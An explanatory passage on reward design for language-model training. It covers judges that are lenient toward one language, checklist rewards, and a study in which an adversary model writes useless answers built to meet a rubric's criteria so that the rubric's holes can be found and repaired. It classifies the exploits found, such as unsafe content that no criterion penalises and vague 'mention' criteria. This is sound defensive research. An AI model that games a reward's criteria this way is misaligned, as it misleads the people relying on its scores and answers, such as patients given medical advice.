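Judges that are more lenient in one language could also make the quality of a bilingual model's answers diverge between its two languages. In a hypothetical example, a model's English and Hindi answers start out equally good, with true quality in each language following a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The judge scores English correctly but adds five points to every Hindi answer, and the developer keeps answers that score at least 80.

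The filter accepts 16% of the English answers and 31% of the Hindi ones. Nearly half of the accepted Hindi answers have a true quality below 80. Suppose training moves each language's average halfway towards the average of its accepted answers, while the spread and the judge's leniency stay the same.

| | True quality, English | True quality, Hindi | Judge's score, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
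| After one round | 77.6 | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| After two rounds | 82.4 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

Hindi falls further behind English in each round, even though the judge always ranks it higher. A threshold of 85 for Hindi would prevent this, as would ranking each answer only against other answers to the same question in the same language.

Real training could turn out better or worse. The filter also accepts almost twice as many Hindi answers, and the extra training data might partly make up for their lower quality. But if the model judges its own answers, how leniently it judges Hindi could change during training.

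Nobody appears to have measured this effect over several rounds. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on their judges' scores, and Yang and colleagues' two-round experiments used preference pairs instead of one threshold. To test the hypothetical, a researcher would have to train on filtered answers in two languages and have people rate a sample in each language after every round.

### Testing the reward before training

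Developers can also try to find a reward's faults before a model learns to exploit them. One approach splits one verdict into a checklist and rewards the model for the share of items it meets. Dash and colleagues used a separate model to check the items, and their IFEval results rose by up to 11.1 points. Mistakes on different items partly cancel out, which makes the reward less noisy.

The drawback of a checklist is partial credit. Suppose one judge gives a single verdict and wrongly passes 30% of bad translations, while another checks ten items and makes independent mistakes on 10% of them. A bad translation should get no reward, so the single verdict has an average squared error of 0.30. If the translation fails five items, the checklist's error is slightly lower, at 0.26. If it fails only one, the checklist gives it an average reward of 0.82, and the squared error rises to 0.68. A translation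 that says a closed pharmacy is open might fail only one item, so that item needs a much larger weight or the power to reject the whole translation.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, test rubrics by trying to cheat them. The judge is a GPT model or a frozen copy of the model in training. Before training on a task,

1. a model writes the task and a rubric for it;
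2. an adversary, also a model, reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets its criteria while being as useless as possible;
3. the same adversary model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric;
4. the judge scores both answers;
5. if the honest answer doesn't win by at least 0.20 points, the system adds criteria that favour it and tries again, up to twice.

One task concerned preventing strokes in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric didn't penalize an answer for miscalculating the patient's stroke risk or for recommending a lower drug dose without the necessary test results. After the rubric was repaired, the average reward for the trained model's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48. The drop was a good sign, because the original rubric had scored those answers too high.

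On a test of professional medical tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the complete method scored 10.9 points higher than one given ordinary training on model-written tasks and rubrics. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the difference was 12.4 points. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from updating the tasks and rubrics as it learned, which raised its score from 0.424 to 0.506. Adding the adversary raised it to 0.533. The smaller model still gained 10.3 points when frozen copies of it filled every role except the one being trained, but only 4.0 when it also had no access to medical reference material.

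The repairs reduced the cheating answer's average lead from 0.43 points to 0.01, but they didn't make the rubrics safe. After the first repair during training, the adversary found another way to cheat in 247 of 293 cases. In the 12,147 failures that Dai and colleagues analysed, a third of the winning answers contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. Another 29% exploited vague wording, such as a criterion that only required an answer to "mention" something. Missing rewards for good content accounted for at most 1% of the failures, so rubric writers should probably spend more effort on describing errors.

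Dai and colleagues didn't test translation, but a developer could use the same method to look for the faults that Liu and colleagues found. The adversary could try answering in the wrong language, copying the source or inventing a clause, and the developer could correct the reward before training began. The method would still miss a mistake shared by the honest translation and the cheating one, because it keeps a new criterion only if one answer meets it and the other doesn't. For example, if both translations mention four rats instead of giving the age of the mice, the repaired rubric still won't include a criterion for the age.
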